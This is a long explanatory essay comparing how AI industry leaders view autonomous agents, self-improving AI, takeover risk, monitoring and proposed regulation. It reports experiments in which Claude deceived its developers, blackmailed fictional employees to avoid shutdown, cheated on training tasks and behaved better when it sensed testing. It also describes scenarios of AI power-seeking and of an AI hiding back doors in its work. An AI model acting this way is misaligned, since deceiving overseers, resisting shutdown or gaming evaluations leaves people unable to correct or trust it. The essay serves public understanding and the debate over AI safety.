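A week after Google announced Spark, Hassabis told Axios that the next year of the agentic era was "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*). He expected AGI in about 2030, possibly 2029. In December he had said it was five to ten years away.

The run is meant to teach society how fast AI is advancing and how badly prepared society is. Hassabis's example was Mythos, a model Anthropic initially withheld because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had surprised businesses and governments, and he called it "a good warning shot across the bow". He said he had deliberately used provocative language, such as "foothills of the singularity", to get governments, economists and the public to act. He complained that his economist friends were still not taking AI seriously enough.

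Hassabis also wanted all AI companies to develop monitoring tools. He mentioned chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and look for signs of deception. This method depends on the reasoning staying readable and honest, and companies would want to find out whether it does before agents become more powerful. A year of agents doing real jobs would give them a lot of reasoning to practise checking.

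Like Altman's gradual release, a practice run is useful only if the early failures are small. People can learn from an agent that leaks a customer's emails, but an engineered pandemic would do too much harm to serve as practice. Yet in the same month, Hassabis predicted that AI could accelerate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats within a year to 18 months, a period that overlaps with the practice year.

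He also assumes that people will use what they learn in time. If AGI arrives in 2029 or 2030, governments have three or four years to notice a failure, agree on its cause and pass a law. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly be the wrong one by the time he spoke. People will probably learn more about misuse than about loss of control, because criminals, unlike an agent with hidden goals, have no reason to wait for a stronger model.

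### Closing the loop and slowing down

The length of the practice run depends partly on how soon AI can take over building AI. Hassabis and Amodei discussed this on stage at Davos in January 2026. The World Economic Forum published a transcript made by speech-recognition software, so the wording may contain small errors.

They called it "closing the loop". The loop is recursive self-improvement, and it closes fully when it no longer needs a person.

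Amodei thought this was coming quickly. Some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He said models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work in six to twelve months, and found it very hard to see how AI could take more than a few years to match people at everything. He accepted that AI could not speed up some parts of the loop, such as making chips.

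Hassabis kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. His doubts were mainly about checking results. He could see the loop working in coding and mathematics, where a computer can test a program or verify a proof, but a new chemical compound may need a laboratory experiment, which takes longer however capable the model is. He thought AI also lacked the ability to come up with a good question or theory. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI that week and said one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary.

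Hassabis and Amodei both wanted more time. Hassabis suggested a "slightly slower pace", which he said would require coordination, and Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

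This leaves out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, none of which had a speaker on stage. At the end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI takes a little longer, and Hassabis agreed that this would be better for the world. She closed the session by replying that the speakers could do something about that.

Hassabis gave a more direct answer to Emily Chang of Bloomberg the same week. She asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing. "I think so," he said, then described his old dream of scientific collaboration as AGI approached. The exchange comes second-hand from a New Savanna blog post, *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces part of Robert Wright's newsletter. His condition is so hard to meet that the answer committed him to little. Chang asked about bigger models, so a company could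 honour such a pause while giving its existing models far more autonomy.

At Stanford in May, Hassabis explained why he would not be the first to slow down. The companies were in a prisoners' dilemma, where each does better by not cooperating even though all would do better if they cooperated. For example, two companies might both want three more months of testing, but if only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so both release at once. He said some form of government involvement was needed to change this.

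His July essay proposed a US standards body, paid for mostly by the industry and modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Companies would share their most capable models with it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Tests for agents could look for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary".

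*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on LessWrong, judged his proposal far better than nothing but insufficient, and argued that his own statements imply more danger and urgency than the proposal reflects. It also noted that the proposal covers only models intended for release. This is a serious gap because Hassabis foresees a risk from AI that helps to build its successors. Such an AI would do that work inside the company, possibly for months before any release, and the 30-day review would come after most of it was done.

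### AI-built AI at Google DeepMind

In May 2026 Hassabis said AI systems were not yet improving on their own. He called the current stage "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. He said all the leading labs were focused on going further, which would clearly speed up research but also bring risks.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

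Hassabis had told staff in August that he was changing roles because AGI was close, according to Euronext. On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview in which his successor, Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different from the October report. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he credited self-improvement with both better models and a faster launch schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

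The two accounts can both be true. Four models in five weeks is fast, but they were versions of one generation with different balances of speed, cost and depth. AI that helps engineers tune and debug four versions would speed up the releases without making the best model improve any faster. AI's contribution may also have grown during the autumn, though six weeks is a short time for it to go from "no significant speed-up" to "a major factor".

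The October report is better evidence about speed because it rests on measurements. Kavukcuoglu was giving a newspaper interview and had a reason to make Google sound fast. When he took over, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would not completely withdraw human oversight, to keep systems that surpass human abilities from getting out of control, according to *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the interview. This rules out a fully closed loop, which is more than Hassabis ruled out at Davos, but it allows almost anything short of one. For example, the share of code changes that involve a human could fall from 88% to 5% without Google completely withdrawing oversight.

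## Dario Amodei: autonomous AI as a danger to be managed while building it

Amodei runs a company that builds AI agents, and he has described how they could go wrong in far more detail than Altman or Hassabis has. He thinks a large population of AI agents could take over the world if it chose to, that people have a good chance of preventing this, and that refusing to build such AI would only leave worse people to build it. He argued this in three long essays between October 2024 and June 2026.

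### A country made of agents

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei described the good that AI might do. He dislikes the term AGI and wrote instead about "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive as early as 2026. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and able to do anything a person can do with a computer and an internet connection, such as ordering materials, directing experiments or giving people instructions.

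Amodei wrote that powerful AI "does not just passively answer questions". It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them autonomously, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Its developer could run millions of copies, separately or together, at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called these agents "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". An equally brilliant system that only answered questions would meet neither his definition of powerful AI nor Altman's definition of AGI.

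The benefits he promises also come from AI that acts. Amodei described a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them by controlling lab robots or telling people what to do, and invents new methods. This was his reply to the many biologists who thought AI could analyse their data but not give them more or better data. He estimated that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. Fifty to 100 years of progress would then take five to ten, which might eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan.

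Amodei cited AlphaFold as his proof of principle, though he admitted it was a narrow tool. AlphaFold is not an agent, so it is not evidence that AI has to run the laboratory.

Non-agentic AI could deliver part of what Amodei wants, because Bengio and colleagues also intended Scientist AI to suggest experiments, which people would have to check and run. Suppose an experiment on cells takes two weeks and a scientist spends half a day checking the plan. The check makes the project less than 4% longer, and 50 scientists could keep 1,000 such projects going. Amodei himself stresses that cells grow at their own speed, however clever the researcher. Human checking would slow software research much more, because an AI could otherwise try hundreds of ideas in an afternoon.

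Even in this optimistic essay, Amodei wanted people to keep control of some decisions. He imagined "AI finance ministers and central bankers" helping poor countries grow by 10% a year, but thought governments should not turn their economic policy over to an AI. He also said he was not proposing to replace judges with AI.

### Neither impossible nor inevitable

Amodei published a companion essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

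Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its people can act ten times as fast as anyone else. He asks what would worry a national security adviser about this country. His list of five risks starts with "autonomy risks", the possibility that the country has hostile intentions of its own. It also includes mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists or governments.

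Amodei thinks the AI country would have a fairly good chance of taking over if it tried. It would have no bodies, but it could control existing robots and pay or manipulate people to do physical work. The risk therefore depends on whether it would try.

Amodei disagrees with people who think AI would never turn on humans. They argue that AI does what people train it to do, and that, like a robot vacuum cleaner, it has no way to acquire an impulse to turn on its owner. Amodei understands this to be the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Amodei answers that training is closer to growing something than to building it, and often goes wrong. AI companies have seen models flatter users, develop obsessions, deceive, blackmail and cheat on programming tasks, although nobody intended them to.

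Others think a takeover is inevitable. Amodei reconstructs their argument in roughly these steps:

1. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug.
2. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them.
3. The model learns this as a general lesson. It comes to want power for its own sake, or it keeps concluding that it needs power for the task at hand.
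4. It treats the real world as one more task and seeks power there, at humanity's expense.

Amodei mainly disputes the third step. Researchers have found it very hard to predict what a model will learn from millions of training tasks, and he thinks people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out to be wrong. He also objects to the picture of a model pursuing one narrow goal by whatever means work best. Models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, from which they pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas". Anthropic believes that later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. This training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so an AI accountant could learn to rule out fraud even when it would raise profits.

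Amodei remains concerned because he accepts what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimists' view, in which models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be persistent and coherent, especially as models get better at long tasks, and some will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game and wins by defeating all the other players, or it might just have a power-hungry personality. He thinks the overall risk can be serious even if each of these scenarios is unlikely.

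Amodei says the danger comes from combining intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability. He would keep the agency and make the agent easier to control, whereas Bengio would remove its goals.

### What Claude did in experiments

Amodei cites three experiments on Anthropic's own models:

- Researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic employees and subverted their instructions, in the belief that it should undermine evil people.
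- Researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down. It sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Models from the other major developers often did the same.
- Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, concluded that it must be a bad person and became destructive in other ways.

Anthropic solved the third problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help researchers understand the training tasks. Because the researchers had asked for it, cheating no longer implied that Claude was bad, and the other destructive behaviour stopped.

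That result fits Amodei's account of personas well. A model that cared only about power would have no reason to behave better when cheating reflected differently on its character. The blackmail experiment supports his account less, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, as the power-seeking argument predicts.

Some critics call such experiments artificial because the scenario practically invites the model to misbehave. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. He adds that the cheating took place in environments Anthropic uses to train its real models. He is also unconvinced that good AIs would keep bad ones in check, because AI companies use similar training methods, so their models may fail in the same way at the same time.

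He also doesn't think companies can rely on testing models before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse.

### Four defences

Amodei's first defence is to give the model a good character. Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which explains the values Claude should hold and describes the sort of person it should be. Amodei believes that models adopt characters during training and then act consistently with them, so a developer should supply a good one. Values are also likely to cover more situations than rules. A rule against helping someone hot-wire a car doesn't cover a request about a boat. Amodei thought it feasible to train Claude during 2026 so that it would almost never go against the spirit of its constitution.

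"Almost never" might not be enough for a country of agents. If 50 million copies each made 100 decisions a day, and one decision in a million was a serious breach, there would be 5,000 breaches every day.

The second defence is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic's researchers can identify tens of millions of features in Claude that correspond to concepts people understand, and can change its behaviour by activating some of them. Amodei compares interpretability to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding a part that will break next month. In principle, researchers could work out how a model would behave in a situation they cannot stage, such as a real opportunity to seize power, and could catch a model that behaves well only during tests.

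Third, Anthropic monitors how its models behave in use, both inside the company and, where customers allow it, outside. It publishes the problems it finds so that other companies can look for them too. Monitoring may catch some failures only after an agent has acted, so it is better suited to mistakes that people can undo.

The fourth is legislation. Amodei did not trust every company to take these precautions voluntarily, and thought competition would make them harder to keep up. Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that require large AI developers to disclose their safety practices and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei wanted these laws to produce evidence about the risks, so that legislators could write stricter and more targeted rules if the evidence justified them.

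None of the four limits what an agent may do. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei describes a defence much closer to Bengio's guardrail, but it is meant to prevent misuse by people. A separate classifier checks Claude's output and blocks anything that would help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, it makes up nearly 5% of running costs. Anthropic was therefore willing to pay for a separate system that could block Claude's output, at least to prevent misuse by customers.

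### The case for building it anyway

Amodei's reasons for building powerful AI begin with its benefits. If AI could compress a century of medical progress into a decade, a long delay would lead to a great many deaths.

Amodei also argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". In his view, the method is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and if one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast.

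Amodei's third reason is that authoritarian states would keep developing powerful AI even if every company in the democracies stopped. He fears that such a state, most likely China, could use it to make its repression permanent and to dominate other countries. He compares the resulting conflict to a war between humans and mice. In 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies would form a coalition to get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from their adversaries and share the benefits with countries that joined. In January 2026 he saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop, a doubt he had also raised at Davos.

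In January 2026, Amodei saw room for a "slight moderation" of the pace of AI development. If export controls on chips held China back, he said, democracies could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. He expected the controls to gain them a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips. Later that year, he argued for a slower pace in two essays called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

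These reasons make a clearer case for powerful AI than for agents. The argument from benefits comes closest to requiring agents, because the virtual biologist has to act. But people could keep much of the benefit by running the experiments themselves.

The argument that nobody can stop AI is weaker for agents. Data and computing power may be enough to produce a knowledgeable model, but companies choose to turn models into useful agents by training them on long tasks and connecting them to tools. Amodei could reply that if one company declined, another would do it, because non-agentic systems are so easy to convert. Keeping AI non-agentic everywhere would require the same cooperation between rivals that he thinks is out of reach.

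Amodei's fear of authoritarian states only partly justifies building autonomous agents. He lists four ways such a state could use AI: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". A swarm of a million drones needs autonomy because people cannot steer each one, but reading intercepted messages and advising a general mostly don't require it. A democracy with the world's best question-answering AI would keep many of the advantages Amodei is afraid of losing, but could be badly outmatched wherever speed decides the result.

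Speed also matters in AI research itself. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Amodei wrote that in a year or two one generation of AI might build the next autonomously. A company that gave up agents would fall behind in this work, so his argument about rivals does favour agents here. But AI research is also the activity that leaves people the least time to find out whether the defences work.

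The clearest reason to build agents is the money to be made from replacing workers. Amodei, whose company is competing for that money, mentions the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn as an obstacle to restraint, not as a reason to build.

Amodei also opposes giving up whole areas of technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy suggested in a 2000 essay. He says the essay had a profound effect on him when it came out, but he finds it too pessimistic. Bengio's proposal is much narrower than Joy's because it would keep the technology and give up one property of it.

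### Did Amodei misstate the argument?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomed much of the January essay but accused Amodei of attacking a strawman. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* he quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI takeover for many years, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both deny that the classic argument is about an AI obsessed with a single goal. Yudkowsky says that people used the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easy to explain. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks would behave the same way, because power would help it get more of all three.

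This is a good objection to Amodei's claim that the pessimists assume a "single, coherent, narrow goal". But Amodei also made a point about how an AI decides what to do, which doesn't depend on how many goals it has. An AI that compares the likely results of every possible action will discover that power is useful, whether it has one goal or a hundred, but one that has learned good working habits may never make the comparison. It might understand that seizing a data centre would help it finish a program on time, and still just write the program.

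Mowshowitz does not expect those habits to last. He thinks psychological complexity helps a mind cope with its limitations, so an advanced enough AI would outgrow it and act more or less optimally. Companies are also training agents to get results on longer and longer tasks, which may reward such calculated behavior. The experiments on Claude cannot show whether he is right, because Claude was much weaker than the AI in question.

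The philosopher Thorstad (2026) gives Amodei some independent support in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He examines the thesis that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek the same means, including power, and argues that none of its leading defences establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. If he is right, the pessimists have not proved their case, but a weaker version of the thesis could still be true, and AI that seeks power could still be dangerous.

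The critics have a better argument about the burden of proof. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, complained in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that Amodei asks for definitive proof that AI will destroy the world, when developers ought to show that it will not. Stewart also discussed the essay in Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an interview with a segment on "The 'Inevitability' Strawman". That label is a little unfair, because Amodei also denies that first principles show disaster to be probable. But this denial does not answer Stewart's argument. The precautionary principle, on which Bengio and colleagues rely, does not require disaster to be probable, and Amodei grants that the harm could be extreme and that nobody knows how likely it is.

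### From transparency to mandatory tests

In June 2026 Amodei made the comparison with planes himself in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes regulating AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. He wrote that transparency laws had been the right approach while the risks were vague, but were no longer enough. He had changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws had also alarmed Hassabis. He thought that biological risks might soon follow and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind".

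Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, or reverse its release. Companies would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and said it intended to back the proposal with substantial funding.

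These rules would bind Anthropic, so the proposal carries more weight than another warning would. Because competitors would have to follow the same rules, Anthropic can accept them more easily.

A test for loss of control can also fail because, as Amodei described in January, a model that recognises it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. Aircraft inspectors do not have this problem. Amodei also wants testers to look for automated research, but the government's power is over deployment, and a model could automate research before it is deployed. The plan that Hassabis published a month later has the same gap.

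Amodei asks for firm limits on autonomy only for weapons. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police. He accepts them for defence against foreign adversaries if they are subject to courts, legislation and senior officers, and suggests that judges or a legal panel might control an off switch. His rules for AI models contain no comparable limit, so once a model had passed its tests, its developer and customers could give it as much autonomy as they liked. He thinks much stricter regulation might be necessary "perhaps relatively soon" if the most powerful AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he does not want to write those rules yet.

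## Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk: personal agents and truth-seeking AI

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei want careful developers to keep powerful agents under control. Zuckerberg worries more about who will control them, and wants to give everyone their own. Musk has called AI an existential threat to humanity, and thinks the most important safeguard is to make it seek the truth. Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies now sell agents that work around the clock.

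### Zuckerberg's case for personal agents

Zuckerberg was already promising in April 2023 to bring agents to billions of people (Robison, 2023). In January 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could serve as "a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). Later that month he said such an agent could be "one of the most important innovations in history" (Fortune, 2025).

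In July 2026, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that the development of agents "has not accelerated in the way we expected" over the previous four months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta’s agentic AI efforts aren’t progressing as fast* (2026).

That September, Meta released a personal assistant called Muse, which went to the top of Apple's App Store. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that a basic version is free and better ones cost $20 or $100 a month. Meta's spending on computing gives Zuckerberg a financial interest in wide demand for agents. Forlini reports that the company planned $145 billion of such capital spending in 2026. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast interview, Zuckerberg recalled deciding to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models.

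Zuckerberg has explained in two signed documents why people should have personal agents. In the first, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he proposed giving everyone a superintelligence that would know them well and help them pursue their own goals. He accused others in the industry of wanting to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output".

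Zuckerberg made the political argument a year later, on 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Because people want different things, he argues, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', however good its makers' intentions, so it could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, as in a democracy, where people and institutions with competing interests check one another. He would give as many people and businesses as possible their own agents, each serving its user's goals.

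Zuckerberg's own agent monitors his sleep and gives him feedback while he trains. It also plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends and orders the ingredients without being asked. This is only a small step beyond giving advice, but he also wants agents to work day and night on people's careers, finances and health.

He illustrates the balance of power with the example of a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems.

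The comparison works for lawyers because a court hears both sides before anything happens. Computer security has no judge, and an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to find and fix all of them first. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He also wants AI companies to give the government partly trained versions of new models, so its engineers can start patching before the release.

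The idea of balance helps even less with biology. If one person's agent designs a pathogen, other people's agents can't cancel it out, because somebody has to develop a treatment, test it and get it to patients in time. Zuckerberg accepts that nobody knows how likely such an attack is, and proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments. These measures are sensible, but the wide spread of agents would make them necessary without providing them.

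Critics also doubt that his plan would spread power. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, points out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open-source AI but said that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit (quoted in Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

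Zuckerberg has partial answers to this. He promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user tells their agent. On the day of the essay, Meta also released Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer and that the company cannot take back. But most people will probably use the more capable agents on Meta's servers, and Meta would have roughly as much control over those agents as it has over Facebook accounts.

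### Has Zuckerberg warned about autonomy?

In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg said only that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open models. Zuckerberg did not mention an AI acting against people's wishes in the letter.

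In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg named loss of control as a risk. He wrote that AI might gain so much power that at best it stopped serving humanity's interests and "at worst puts humanity in peril". He gave no probability or date. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), an interview released the same day, he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss. Over a year, he had become more explicit about the danger but less cautious about open source.

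Zuckerberg warns that an AI, like a company or a government, might hold too much power. He writes that letting an AI direct its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself", even if many people do not share those goals, as long as people keep the balance of power. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have not made that claim, and Bengio's proposal is meant to prevent AI from directing its own goals.

The remark comes in a passage about recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg thinks that once AI can improve itself, any company that does not let its AI direct substantial computing power to that work will fall behind. He also says that an AI doing this is "by definition" advancing its own goals. That is wrong, because OpenAI's research agents work on problems that people choose, and AI could speed up research a great deal this way. In September 2026, OpenAI was still withholding the degree of autonomy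 that Zuckerberg treats as unavoidable.

As a safeguard, he proposes reserving the significant majority of computing power for people's own purposes. He also wants the companies to watch self-improving systems carefully and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour.

His own figures make the reservation look weak. He suggests that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. Suppose people's agents have 80% of the world's computing power and the self-improving AI has 20%. If only that AI becomes 100 times as efficient, it has 20 units of intelligence to their 0.8, or 25 times as much. For people's agents to stay ahead, the AI's share of computing power would have to be below 1%.

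Zuckerberg could reply that the improvement would spread, since he says companies in this industry copy one another within months. People's agents would then also become 100 times as efficient, restoring the balance. But they would be running on methods invented by an AI with its own goals, and Bengio and colleagues feared that such an AI could hide a back door in its work. People would have to trust the AI more as they relied more on its inventions to keep up with it.

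### Checks between agents

Unlike most AI companies, Zuckerberg defines alignment as an agent sharing its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than its maker's values. He complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. His definition is nearly the opposite of Scientist AI, Bengio's proposal to build AI without goals.

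He then argues that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, companies must have aligned them with individuals' interests, because people won't hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust. The same reasoning would imply that Facebook and Instagram are well aligned, since billions of people use them, but Altman has called social media feeds an example of misaligned AI. Widespread use is good evidence that an agent seems trustworthy from day to day, but little evidence of what it would do given a chance to escape control.

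To act as checks, the agents also have to differ from one another. In a July 2026 video advertising its vision of AI, Meta accused others of spreading gloom and mentioned the "3.5 billion people" it had reached, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). If a third of those people took up Muse, more than a billion agents would be copies of a few models. Each would have its own user and instructions, but they would all share any flaw from training. For example, two neighbours' agents might bargain against each other over a fence and still both resist being switched off.

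Zuckerberg acknowledges some of this difficulty. He says the balance would be stronger with several companies whose models had different values. Amodei doubts this would be enough, since models trained in similar ways may fail together.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, objected that models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Chan and Ortutay report that he asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Zuckerberg's theory requires only that the systems people control outweigh those they don't. But once systems are as capable as Aguirre describes, people may no longer be able to tell which ones they control.

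In a mid-September post on X, as copied on the forum Free Republic, Zuckerberg (2026) added an argument from incentives. He predicted that any company that neglects alignment will fall behind, which is much the same case as Altman's claim that a good product is a safe one. He also pointed to liability, since companies may have to pay for harm their models cause.

Liability improves on Altman's argument because victims can sue even if they weren't customers. It works less well for a catastrophe, since a company can't pay out more than it has. It also depends on finding out whose agent did the damage, which could be very hard when someone unknown runs an open model on their own laptop.

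Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and he used the delay to argue that companies can take such steps without an agreement to slow down. The delay is better evidence of caution than anything in the essay, because Meta lost time in a race it was losing. But it postponed customers' access to an agent and did not change how much the agent could do on its own.

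### Musk's estimate of the danger

Musk's best-documented remarks on the dangers of AI come from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025. He called it smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline at once, then asked, "Will this be bad or good for humanity?" According to Fortune (2025), he thought it would most likely be good, but said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". CBS News reports that he also found the pace of AI development a little "terrifying".

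"Most likely" is a vague estimate that could mean either a 5% or a 40% chance of a bad outcome, and that difference is enormous for a risk everyone shares. Wanting to see what happens also doesn't justify building the technology. A person can watch without taking part, and most of the people who would suffer from a bad outcome have not reconciled themselves to it.

Musk once described AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasts that warning with xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which AI companies usually report their safety tests. Musk's warnings have sometimes been stronger than Altman's, but in this case his company told the public less about its precautions.

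Yank-Jacobs notes that by September 2026 Musk had joined Altman and Amodei in calling for the industry to pace its development of AI. In July 2025, by contrast, he was ready to see how things turned out.

### An honest "super genius child"

On AI safety, Musk said at the same launch that "the most important thing is for any AI to be truth-seeking" and that developers can teach it to be truthful and honourable (TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update*). Engadget (2025) reports that he compared AI to a "super genius child" whose parents can teach it the right values, even though it will one day outsmart them.

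The comparison resembles Amodei's hope of giving Claude a good character. It also implies that control is temporary, because parents lose their authority over grown children and have to rely on how they raised them. They usually can, because children, unlike an AI, share their parents' biology and grow up slowly among other people.

In the days before the launch, the previous Grok model had praised Adolf Hitler on X, which showed how hard it can be to instill good values in a model. In a statement quoted by CBS News, xAI said it was "training only truth-seeking" and would ban hate speech before Grok posted. Musk blamed the incident on Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated".

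If Musk was right about the cause, the episode also points to a problem for Zuckerberg, because an agent that takes on its user's aims will take on bad ones unless something stops it. Zuckerberg relies on legal and safety boundaries for this. Musk wants the AI to have its own values so that it can resist a malicious user, but such an AI can also resist a well-meaning user who tries to switch it off.

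### Macrohard and Grok Bot

Less than a week after the launch, Musk announced a "multi-agent AI software company" in a post that The Daily Star's *Musk launches new company called ‘Macrohard’* dates to 14 July 2025. Grok would create hundreds of specialised agents to write code and to generate and understand images and video. The system would then imitate people using the finished software "until the result is excellent", according to the text of the post in Fanatical Futurist (2025).

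On 22 August Musk named the project Macrohard, a joke about Microsoft. NDTV reported that he called it "a purely AI software company" and reasoned that since companies like Microsoft make no physical hardware themselves, it should be possible to "simulate them entirely with AI".

Altman imagined software agents that needed a lot of supervision, whereas Musk describes a system with no human supervisor, in which AI writes the software and also plays the customer who judges it. That would be very fast, but it would repeat the problem of the faulty reward. If the simulated customers liked a payroll program because it never showed an error message, the agents could get high ratings by hiding the errors, and nobody would find out until an employee wasn't paid.

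In 2026 the plan became more specific. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI and Tesla Launch “Macrohard,” a Playful Dig at Microsoft* describes a joint project with Tesla, Musk's car company. Grok acts as a "navigator" that directs a second agent, built by Tesla, which watches live video of a computer screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. The month after SpaceX bought xAI, Musk said the system could in principle imitate "the function of entire companies", according to a news report republished by LexisNexis.

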